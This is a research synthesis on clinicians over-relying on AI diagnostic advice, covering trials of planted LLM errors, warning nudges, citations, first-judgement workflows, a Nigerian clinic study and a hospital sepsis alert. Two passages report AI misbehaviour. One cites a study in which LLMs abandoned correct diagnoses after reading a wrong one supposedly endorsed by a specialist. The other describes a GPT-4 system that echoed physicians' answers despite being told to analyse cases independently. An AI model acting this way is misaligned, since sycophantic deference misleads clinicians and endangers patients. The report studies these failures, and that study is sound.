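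The adjusted difference between 57% and 40% was 17.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. The data are compatible with anything from no overreliance to a large amount of it, and Cusacovich and colleagues describe the finding only as a possible signal. Showing the suggestions raised agreement with the assistant by about as much when it was right (18 points) as when it was wrong (17 points). If a larger study found the same pattern, it would mean that physicians moved towards the assistant's answers whether or not they were right.

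Physicians still did better with the assistant overall because it was right more often than wrong. The share of consultations in which at least one of their three diagnoses was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6% after adjustment. The gain was concentrated in the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant, which is consistent with physicians abandoning correct judgements to follow wrong advice. However, the researchers ranked difficulty by how well physicians had done without help. Cases in which unassisted physicians did well partly by chance would therefore be ranked as easy, and the assistant would look more harmful in them than it was. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

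### What planted errors say about practice

Cusacovich and colleagues had to wait for the assistant to fail, so they had only 98 relevant consultations across both conditions. Planting errors avoids this problem, but researchers then choose the number of errors. In the Pakistani trial, the researchers altered three cases, so half of the recommendations for one group were wrong. That proportion does not measure how often GPT-4o errs, and the average score would have dropped less if they had altered only one case.

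To estimate harm, a hospital needs to know how often its tool is wrong and how often a wrong output changes a clinician's decision. The trial provides evidence only on the second. Suppose 29% of wrong recommendations cause a clinician to miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have made, as in the rough calculation above. A tool that is wrong in half of cases would then cause about 145 extra missed diagnoses per 1,000 cases, while one that is wrong in 5% would cause about 15. The hospital could estimate the error rate by running the tool in shadow mode on its own patients.

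The 29% figure might not hold for a working tool, for the same reasons as in the mammogram experiment. Frequent errors can make users suspicious, and real errors tend to fall in unclear cases. Physicians would have got some of those cases wrong without the AI, as happened in the copilot study, so the AI adds less harm than the number of accepted errors suggests.

Clinicians other than physicians also accept wrong advice, including in studies designed differently from these two. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on cases like those in the Pakistani trial. But the researchers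 wrote the trial's errors themselves, so it is still informative about how physicians respond when a better model fails.

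## A trial of warnings shown beside the AI's advice

After finding that trained physicians still followed wrong ChatGPT advice, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether on-screen warnings would help. They posted the results in June 2026 as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option. The 72 physicians had all taken a course on using LLMs. Each diagnosed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations and randomly assigned physicians to see the recommendations with or without the nudge.

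The nudge had two parts, which appeared when a physician opened the panel containing the advice. The first, at the top, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, shown in every case as a reminder that the model is sometimes wrong. This figure never changed. The second, below it, was an accuracy rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation.

A model's accuracy on test sets can differ greatly from its accuracy on the cases where it is used. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so any accuracy figure above 50% overstated their reliability. A hospital that displayed a test-set score could mislead its staff in the same way if the tool did worse on the hospital's patients.

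### How the researchers produced the colours

According to the trial's registry record, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's test-set accuracy, orange if it was at or above that figure but under 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if the test-set accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and give a red light, while ratings of 100%, 98% and 96% would average 98% and give an orange one. Green required a rating of 100% from all three models, so a correct recommendation could easily get an orange light.

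The method therefore didn't use the researchers' knowledge of where the errors were, and a hospital could copy it. Neither the registry record nor the trial's abstract lists the colours of the altered recommendations, so it is unclear how closely the colours matched the errors. If all three altered recommendations were red and the other three were green or orange, the trial shows that physicians benefit from an alarm that finds every error, but it provides little evidence about a less accurate alarm.

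Planted errors are also probably easier to detect with this method than real ones. GPT-5.1 rated altered versions of advice from ChatGPT-5.1. If the model had originally reached the right diagnosis, it could detect that the altered text was wrong. But a model may rate its own mistake highly because it lacks the knowledge to detect it. Using two models from other companies provides some protection, but they may do poorly on the same cases.

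Confident wording could mislead the raters too. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that five LLMs' diagnostic accuracy fell to 35.5% after they read a wrong diagnosis that a specialist had supposedly endorsed. The models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A well-argued but wrong recommendation might similarly sway a model that rates it. Before adopting such lights, a hospital would need to test them on errors that its tool made on its own.

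### What the nudge changed

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The scoring scheme, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces from the registry, again gave most of the points for choosing the most likely diagnosis. If each case was worth at most 30 points and the whole gain came from that choice, the nudge led to about three more correct diagnoses for every four physicians, who each saw six cases.

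In the earlier Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the nudge might recover about half of the loss, though the interval runs from a tenth of it to nearly all of it. The comparison is also rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different groups of physicians.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with right and wrong advice, and the abstract gives no separate result for right advice. A gain of 20 points with wrong advice and a loss of 5 with right advice would produce almost the same average, as would a gain of 15 with wrong advice and no change with right advice. The first pattern would mean that the nudge had caused some underreliance. A hospital whose tool is usually right would need to know which pattern occurred.

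The researchers registered two outcomes, the reasoning score and the accuracy of the leading diagnosis. Neither measures how long physicians took or how often they opened the advice, and both of these could help explain the result. Physicians had about 75 minutes for all six cases, so extra checking on a case with a red light left less time for the rest. A physician who saw two red lights might also have stopped opening the panel. Skipping the advice would raise scores in a trial where half of it was wrong, but it would usually make diagnoses worse in a clinic with a good tool.

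The trial also cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the lights. Doing so would take two more groups, one shown only the figure and one shown only the lights. Another group could be shown randomly coloured lights. If those physicians also improved, the benefit would come from the interruption, and a hospital could get it without running three models to rate every output.

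### Standing disclaimers

Interface warnings can work in at least four ways. A standing disclaimer is meant to lower the user's general expectation of accuracy, a confidence signal directs attention to particular outputs, a link to the source makes checking easier, and a forced pause delays acceptance. The nudge combined a confidence signal with a standing notice more specific than a disclaimer.

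The most familiar disclaimer is probably "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses, read an argument for the other diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT, and could then switch. Students who saw the disclaimer switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

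The confidence interval for this difference was wide (odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.46 to 2.59), so the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Few students followed the advice even without the warning, so the warning could do little to reduce that number. The researchers had also made every case ambiguous, so a student who switched hadn't necessarily accepted a wrong answer.

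A warning worked better in a simpler task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 university students classify invented tissue samples as having mostly dark or mostly light cells. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, all with the same mixture of colours. On these samples, the error rate was 29% among students told nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% among those told that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% among those told that 20% were wrong. The three groups did about equally well on the other samples, so there was no sign that the warning made students reject good advice.

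The difference between the error-rate and accuracy messages could be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that a tool should display its error rate instead of its accuracy. The error-rate message was clearly better than no message only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. In another experiment by Vicente and Matute, a general warning about errors and biases also helped. In a third, however, students with the AI and a warning still made more errors than students who worked alone.

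The two studies are compatible if a reminder helps mainly when checking is easy. The tissue samples could be checked at a glance, whereas the ambiguous cases contained nothing that would settle the diagnosis. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, even a direct instruction to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice did not reliably help. It improved performance in one of four experiments and had no effect or a slightly harmful one in the others.

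Repetition also weakens warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI systems often attach the same disclaimer to many kinds of response. A physician who sees the same words under a correct dose and a dangerous one has no reason to check the second more carefully. *But it sounded confident* found that disclaimers had mixed effects on lay people's willingness to seek a second opinion after reading medical advice from a chatbot. Developers seem to be abandoning disclaimers. EMARKETER reports a study in which the share of AI answers to medical queries that carried a warning fell from 26% in 2022 to 1% in 2025.

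### Confidence signals

A confidence signal can vary between outputs, so it can show a busy clinician where to look. The nudge trial is the best evidence that such a signal improves clinicians' decisions, although it tested the lights only together with the accuracy figure. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya use traffic-light alerts when treating patients.

Clinicians can still accept a model's errors when they see its uncertainty scores. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model that displayed these scores. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The study had no comparison without scores, so the result doesn't show whether the scores prevented some errors.

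A signal may also lead clinicians to check less. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* describes a study in which nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn around spinal tuberculosis on scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, they took an average of 38.6 seconds per review instead of 45.2, and their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. These averages don't show whether the physicians spent less time on good outlines while still checking poor ones carefully, which would be a benefit, or sped up on all of them, which would increase the risk of overreliance.

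The signal's form matters because clinicians may not read much of the screen. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched and interviewed 12 clinicians as they worked through cases with AI tools. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language and often scanned an answer for a single cue that confirmed what they thought. A coloured light is quicker to read than a sentence about probabilities, but clinicians could take a green light as confirmation and stop looking.

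Hospitals that test a signal should measure decisions, because trust can fall without changing them, as the pilot study of mostly nurses showed. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* suggests that people may accept advice they doubt because it is plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. A red light might increase their doubt without making the advice easier to verify.

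### Links to the source

A citation can make verification easier by taking the clinician to the evidence, as in the chart-search assistants at Stanford and Duke, but people often don't open the link. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier question-answering study in which participants clicked a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Listing sources was still associated with less overreliance in that study, perhaps because the researchers had chosen reputable and accurate ones. In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict on a factual claim. The 208 participants, who were not experts, overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information they had.

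Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when physicians do look at the sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an LLM's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases in which following the AI could have turned a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one.

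| What the physician did | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician initially wrong: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician initially right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the LLM's wrong one, but almost never when no source did. Citations were usually a good guide, so the physicians were not being careless. On questions that three physicians rated, the LLM was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

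These figures don't prove that the citations caused the switches. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources generously, and no group saw the answers without citations. The instruction to rate every source also made physicians read more closely than they might in a clinic, where they could treat an answer as supported just because it had a citation.

A source can be genuine and relevant without showing that the advice suits the patient. In the example of the woman with a bladder infection, if the AI cited a guideline that recommends nitrofurantoin, a physician who opened it would find that the AI had reported it correctly. Only her kidney result would show the error. An assistant that recommends treatment therefore needs to link to the patient's record as well as to the medical literature.

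### Forced pauses

Disclaimers, signals and links all leave checking to the user, and some users check much more than others. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied nine senior and seven junior clinicians and found significantly more active verification by the seniors in the interaction logs. A forced pause instead applies to everyone. The tool might withhold the accept button for a few seconds, ask for a reason, or require the clinician to enter a diagnosis before it shows its own. Researchers call this last version cognitive forcing.

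The order in which clinicians see things seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu, whose team ran the skin-image study, as saying that people deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first. This supports asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice, but it isn't evidence that a delay alone makes anyone check that advice.

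Older research on nudges gives forced pauses some indirect support. Penn LDI describes a review of 39 studies of nudges aimed at clinicians, 73% of which significantly improved decisions. The most effective nudges changed the default option, such as the number of opioid pills in a prescription, or made clinicians opt out. Reminders that only gave information did not significantly change behaviour. However, a default can improve a decision without anyone thinking about it, so these results don't show that clinicians checked more.

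A pause also delays clinicians on every output, including the correct ones. If it adds 20 seconds to each of 1,000 outputs, clinicians lose about five and a half hours. A hospital could save most of that time by requiring the pause only when a confidence signal is low, but the pause's usefulness would then depend on how well the signal identifies errors.

### How many warnings are false

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and shows a warning on 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. A warning that performed this well would look good in most validation reports.

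| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 warnings, 95 (70%) are false. Right outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that flagging a tenth of them produces more warnings than flagging four fifths of the wrong ones. The warnings are still useful. If each check takes two minutes, checking the 135 flagged outputs takes four and a half hours and could uncover 40 errors, while checking all 1,000 takes more than 33 hours and could uncover 50.

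But clinicians who check the warnings will find nothing wrong seven times out of ten, which can lead to alert fatigue. Some clinicians may instead reject flagged advice without checking it. If they rejected a fifth of the 95 correct outputs that carried a warning, they would lose 19 good suggestions.

Outputs with no warning may falsely reassure clinicians. Only 10 of these 865 are wrong, or about 1 in 87, compared with 1 in 20 before the warnings existed. Clinicians therefore have good reason to check them less, which makes the ten remaining errors harder to catch.

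Together, the two effects can leave patients worse off than having no warnings. Suppose clinicians without warnings catch 30% of wrong outputs, or 15 of the 50. When the warnings are new, they catch 24 of the 40 flagged errors but only one of the ten unflagged ones, 25 in total. A year later, they are tired of false alarms and catch 12 of the 40 and one of the ten. That is 13 in total, two fewer than without warnings.

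The proportion of false warnings depends heavily on how often the tool errs. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong outputs that trigger a warning and *f* the share of right outputs that trigger one, then the share of warnings that are false is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *s* at 80% and *f* at 10%, the results for three error rates are as follows.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Warnings | False warnings | Share false | Wrong outputs with no warning |
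|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 11% | 100 |
| 50 | 135 | 95 | 70% | 10 |
| 10 | 107 | 99 | 93% | 2 |

The first row has the same error rate as the nudge trial. Physicians in that trial had good reason to take a warning seriously, and with only six cases they had little time to tire of the warnings. If the same lights were used on a tool that errs in 5% of cases, a far larger share of its warnings would be false, so the 7.6-point gain might shrink or disappear over months of use. The last row shows that if the AI improves but the signal does not, each warning becomes less believable.

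A hospital can raise the threshold for a warning to reduce false alarms, but more errors will then pass without one. To choose a threshold, it could run the signal in shadow mode and ask reviewers to judge a sample of outputs. The sample must include outputs that triggered no warning, or the reviewers won't find the errors the signal misses.

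## Two studies in which clinicians could judge the case before seeing the AI's advice

Requiring clinicians to write down their own judgement before they see an AI's advice forces them to pause and gives them something to compare the advice with. If the software stores the clinician's first answer, the AI's output and the final answer, an analyst can also see what the AI changed.

Suppose a physician first writes "kidney stone", the AI suggests appendicitis, and the physician switches to appendicitis. The AI corrected a mistake if surgery confirms appendicitis, but the physician abandoned a correct diagnosis if a scan shows a stone. If the log left out the first diagnosis, it would show only that the physician agreed with the AI.

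In Chanda and colleagues' study of LLM answers with citations, physicians wrote down their own answers before seeing the LLM's. When the LLM was wrong, they still abandoned about a third of their correct first answers, so writing down an answer first doesn't stop people from giving it up.

### A custom GPT-4 system as first or second opinion

In an earlier trial, physicians using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a system designed for collaboration would do better. They customised GPT-4 with a detailed prompt and gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

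The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's opinion first. These physicians pasted the case into the system and could read its five possible diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's opinion, and kept or revised what they had written.

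The system also produced a synthesis showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The synthesis appeared automatically when the physician had answered first and was optional when the AI had answered first. Physicians could then question the system. One noticed that it had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F.

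| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives a score of 90% for the AI alone, which is close to the AI's median score. The 75% in the first row is from the physicians' initial answers, before the same physicians saw the AI's opinion. The rise to 82% therefore includes any benefit of looking at the case again. Physicians who knew that help was coming may also have put less effort into their first answers.

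Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 3.0 percentage points higher overall than those who judged the case first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Judging first may therefore have caused some underreliance on the AI, if physicians who had committed to an answer were slower to accept a better one.

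A physician who copied the AI's leading answers every time would have scored about 87%, so the trial favoured deference. The researchers planted no errors, so the scores don't show which order protects better against wrong advice. When the AI went first, physicians gave no initial answer, so the researchers also couldn't tell copying from independent agreement.

Among physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. A case with a lower score is worth reviewing, though the drop doesn't prove that the physician accepted an AI error. Fourteen of the 43 physicians entered nothing beyond the required text, yet all 14 changed their answers. They may have checked the AI's points against the case, but they didn't question the system about them.

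### When the AI has seen the physician's answer

The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. To test whether it did, Everett and colleagues examined a random sample of 58 cases, half from each workflow. The AI's list included all three diagnoses from a physician working on the same case in 48% of cases when it had received that physician's answer, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and GPT-4o judged which items matched, but the difference in diagnoses is large.

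If an AI's list of five diagnoses repeats three of the physician's, it can add only two new ones. A physician who began with a wrong diagnosis might also see it in the AI's list and take this as confirmation. The log would then record agreement between two opinions that were not independent.

Software could prevent this by sending the AI only the case and withholding its answer until the physician has responded. But in a clinic, the AI would still depend on the clinician's account of the patient, because clinicians write the notes it reads.

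### Care plans at two Nigerian clinics

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, examined what happens when an AI has to rely on such notes. They worked with 21 community health workers at two outpatient clinics in Kano. These workers have a three-year diploma and may be the main providers of care where doctors are scarce. The LLM was GPT-4, according to Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Each of the 660 patient visits followed the same steps:

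1. A health worker saw the patient and drafted a care plan.
2. The LLM read the note and gave feedback, and the health worker could revise the plan.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to eligible patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The physician reviewed the results and rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

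After seeing the LLM's feedback, health workers changed the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. They reported that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and made an error in 0.5%, but in a survey at the end, 56% agreed that it had made errors. Health workers had to write an explanation to report an error during a visit, which may have discouraged reports.

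The on-site physicians saw much less benefit. Among the 450 patients with usable ratings, they found at least one error in 64% of the first drafts, and the feedback reduced this share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but tests the physicians considered unhelpful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Physicians who guessed which plan was AI-assisted were right 58% of the time. They tended to favour the plan they believed was assisted, so prejudice against AI doesn't explain the result.

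Having their own draft did little to help health workers choose between good and bad advice. The LLM recommended 3.8 changes per patient. Health workers followed 37% of the changes that would bring their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would move it further away. They were more selective about prescriptions (52% and 35%) than about laboratory tests (48% and 45%). Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the recommendations. Also, a departure from the physician's plan isn't always a mistake.

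A first judgement offers less protection when the clinician lacks the knowledge to make a good one. The health workers would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that the workers also knew no one would carry out their plans, so they may have taken less care than usual.

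Physicians also rely more on AI outside their own field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans and then revised them after seeing AI advice. They left 22.1% of their plans unchanged in familiar clinic cases but only 7.5% in specialist cases. Relying on the AI helped here, because adherence to practice recommendations in the specialist cases rose from 30.2% to 60.4% and very few edits made a plan worse.

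### Different verdicts on the same patients

In the Nigerian study, academic physicians also reviewed the records of 59 patients, with two reviewers for each patient. They read the on-site physician's notes, the test results and both versions of the health worker's plan, but they never saw the patient. The table shows how the LLM's feedback changed the share of plans with each problem, according to each group of doctors.

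| Problem with the plan | Change according to academic reviewers (percentage points) | Change according to on-site physicians (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Possible short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Possible long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |

All three improvements were statistically significant in the reviewers' ratings, but none were in the on-site physicians' ratings. The reviewers also judged the revised plan less harmful than the draft more often than they judged it more harmful, by 25 points. The on-site physicians favoured the draft on harm by 7 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

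The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the draft as very harmful or the two versions as very different, so the figures don't describe typical visits. The sample is also small. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, the 12-point gap between the groups on any error has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 25 points. The evidence is stronger for the 32-point gap in their preferences between the versions, which has an interval of roughly 6 to 59 points.

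It is also unclear which group was right. Abaluck and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In one case, a health worker had planned to give naproxen to a woman with a painful leg joint. The LLM's feedback was that her blood pressure was 163/107 and that the drug could raise it further. A reviewer might think this averted an important danger, while an on-site physician might doubt that treating her blood pressure was a priority for her or would work. But the academic reviewers had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risk.

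Laboratory tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on either group's opinion. In the table, patients without the condition are those who tested negative or had no relevant symptoms.

| Condition | Positive results | Of these, test ordered in draft | Of these, test ordered in revised plan | Tests ordered for patients without the condition, draft | Tests ordered for patients without the condition, revised plan |
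|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 300 | 278 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 38 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 60 |
| Total | 79 | 19 | 20 | 362 | 376 |

Despite all the revisions, health workers ordered the right test for only one more of the 79 positive results. In one malaria case, the LLM correctly advised confirming a positive test before treatment, but the health worker then deleted the test and kept the antimalarial drug.

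The on-site physicians' plans included the right test for only 16 of the 79, so they are an imperfect standard too. The extra tests may have been worthwhile, because they cost about 50 cents each and a missed case can be serious. But errors in treating the three conditions hardly changed either. The health workers' treatment was wrong in 7.4% of assessments before the feedback, and the feedback lowered this by a statistically insignificant 0.4 percentage points.

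### What an audit of notes can miss

An LLM can make a plan fit the note better, and an auditor who reads the same note will see an improvement. But if the health worker never asked about an important symptom, neither the LLM nor the auditor can take it into account. Abaluck and colleagues partly tested the effect of this missing information by generating new feedback from the on-site physician's description of each patient. The advice on laboratory tests then matched the physician's plan more closely, but the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from it, so missing information explains only part of the problem.

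If notes improve more than care does, an audit of notes overstates safety. For the 59 patients, an audit based on the academic reviewers' ratings would have reported a 16-point fall in plans with errors, but the doctors who had examined the patients found a fall of about 4 points. An audit can also undercount overreliance if the record lacks the evidence that the AI was wrong. A reviewer could tell that nitrofurantoin was a mistake for the woman with a bladder infection only because someone had tested her kidneys.

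A hospital could check its audit by having a second clinician examine a small random sample of patients before reading the first clinician's notes. If note reviewers found errors in 10 of 200 visits and the second clinicians found errors in 25, the hospital would know its audit was missing many errors. It could also track patient outcomes. The first quality ratings at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya came from notes. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre reports that a randomized trial of an AI tool in Kenyan primary care found better decision-making but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes.

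### The cost in time and the risk of token answers

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, that would add about half an hour. Using the AI at all may also add time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomized trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

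Busy clinicians who must answer first might type a token answer, such as "infection?", and then copy the AI's. All six physicians who broke the instructions were in the group that had to answer first, and their lapses included pasting in the case without their own answers. They were paid volunteers with a facilitator present, so compliance could be worse in a crowded clinic. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) reports that ophthalmologists recognised the danger of anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first answer one sees, but worried that countermeasures would lengthen procedures.

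A token first answer gives the clinician nothing to compare the AI's advice with. It also makes the AI look more useful than it is, because the log will show a correct final answer replacing a poor first one even if the clinician could have reached the correct one alone. The token answer may also influence the AI's advice if the system passes it to the AI. A hospital could search the log for first answers that clinicians entered within seconds or reused word for word, but speed isn't proof of carelessness, since an experienced physician may recognise shingles at a glance.

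A hospital could reduce the burden by requiring a first answer less often, such as only for high-risk decisions. Requiring one in a random tenth of visits would cut the half hour to about three minutes and let the hospital estimate how often the AI changes decisions, but clinicians would not be prompted to think first in the other visits. The hospital could also require first answers only from junior clinicians, for whom *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* recommends cognitive forcing. But their first answers are more likely to be wrong, so comparing them with the AI's would be a less reliable check.

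## A sepsis alert introduced hospital by hospital

A hospital can also ask clinicians to record a judgement after the AI's advice appears, as it does with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), an alert for sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and patients who receive antibiotics early are less likely to die. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed TREWS, and one of them, Suchi Saria, founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells it. Five Johns Hopkins hospitals introduced it one after another.

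### What the clinician sees and records

TREWS is a machine-learning model, not an LLM, trained on five years of hospital records. It estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from laboratory results, vital signs, notes and medical history. When the risk is high enough, an icon appears beside the patient's name in the EHR, without a pop-up. A physician or nurse practitioner who clicks on the icon sees the measurements behind the alert, with stars on the most influential ones. The clinician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Clinicians can also ignore the alert.

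This step separates opening an alert from agreeing with it. It records whether the clinician agreed with each alert, but not what they would have decided without it.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS at one hospital. The clinicians had little time to study the starred measurements, but they valued being able to check an alert by looking at the patient. At clinicians' request, the developers had delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ damage, which gave up some warning time but let clinicians verify the alert.

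### The rollout at Johns Hopkins

Howard County General Hospital was the first to have the alert in all its emergency and inpatient units, by April 2018. Suburban Hospital followed by October 2018, Bayview Medical Center by February 2019, Johns Hopkins Hospital by April and Sibley Memorial Hospital by May. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, describe the steps at each hospital:

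1. The team set the alert threshold to catch 80% of the sepsis cases in that hospital's past records.
2. The alert ran in the background, as in shadow mode, while the team tracked how many alerts different groups of patients would trigger.
3. A subset of users tried it.
4. All emergency and inpatient units received it, and weekly emails reported the number of alerts, their performance and how clinicians used them.

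The same threshold can produce many more false alerts at one hospital than at another. The team fixed the share of cases caught and let the number of false alerts vary. The background run showed the total workload before any clinician had to deal with it.

### How often clinicians confirmed the alert

By March 2020, TREWS had screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them, including 82% of the visits that the researchers later classified as sepsis. Clinicians recorded a verdict on 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. In most earlier studies of such tools, clinicians responded to 6% to 45% of alerts.

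Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. A high response rate doesn't show whether those verdicts were right, but the published counts can be used to build a rough version of the two-by-two table for reliance.

| Clinician's verdict | Later classified as sepsis | Not classified as sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Not confirmed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians did not confirm 29% of the alerts on patients with sepsis, which suggests underreliance. They confirmed about 25% of the alerts on patients without sepsis, and those confirmations were almost half of the total.

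Not all of these 5,256 confirmations were cases of a physician accepting a false alert. Researchers disagree about how to identify sepsis from records, and a physician might have suspected it without the alert. The classification can also hide overreliance, because it counts orders that indicate a suspected infection. A clinician who believed a false alert and placed such orders could make the patient look more like a real case. Henry, Adams and colleagues say overreliance could cause harm, for example through unnecessary antibiotics, but they could not measure it. A hospital could ask physicians to review a sample of confirmed cases without seeing the alert, the verdict or the orders that followed.

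Bayesian Health (2026) cites "1 in 3 cases were physician confirmed" as evidence of accurate detection. This treats every confirmation as proof that the alert was right. If clinicians became less careful and confirmed more false alerts, the tool would appear more accurate.

The company's study for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which cleared the commercial product in 2026, used a more independent standard, in which physicians judged the records of all patients whom a computer had not already ruled out. According to the FDA's *510(k) Summary*, which Bayesian Health prepared, the product flagged 79.4% of 233 visits with sepsis within 24 hours of onset (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). The study missed its target, which required the whole interval to lie above 80%.

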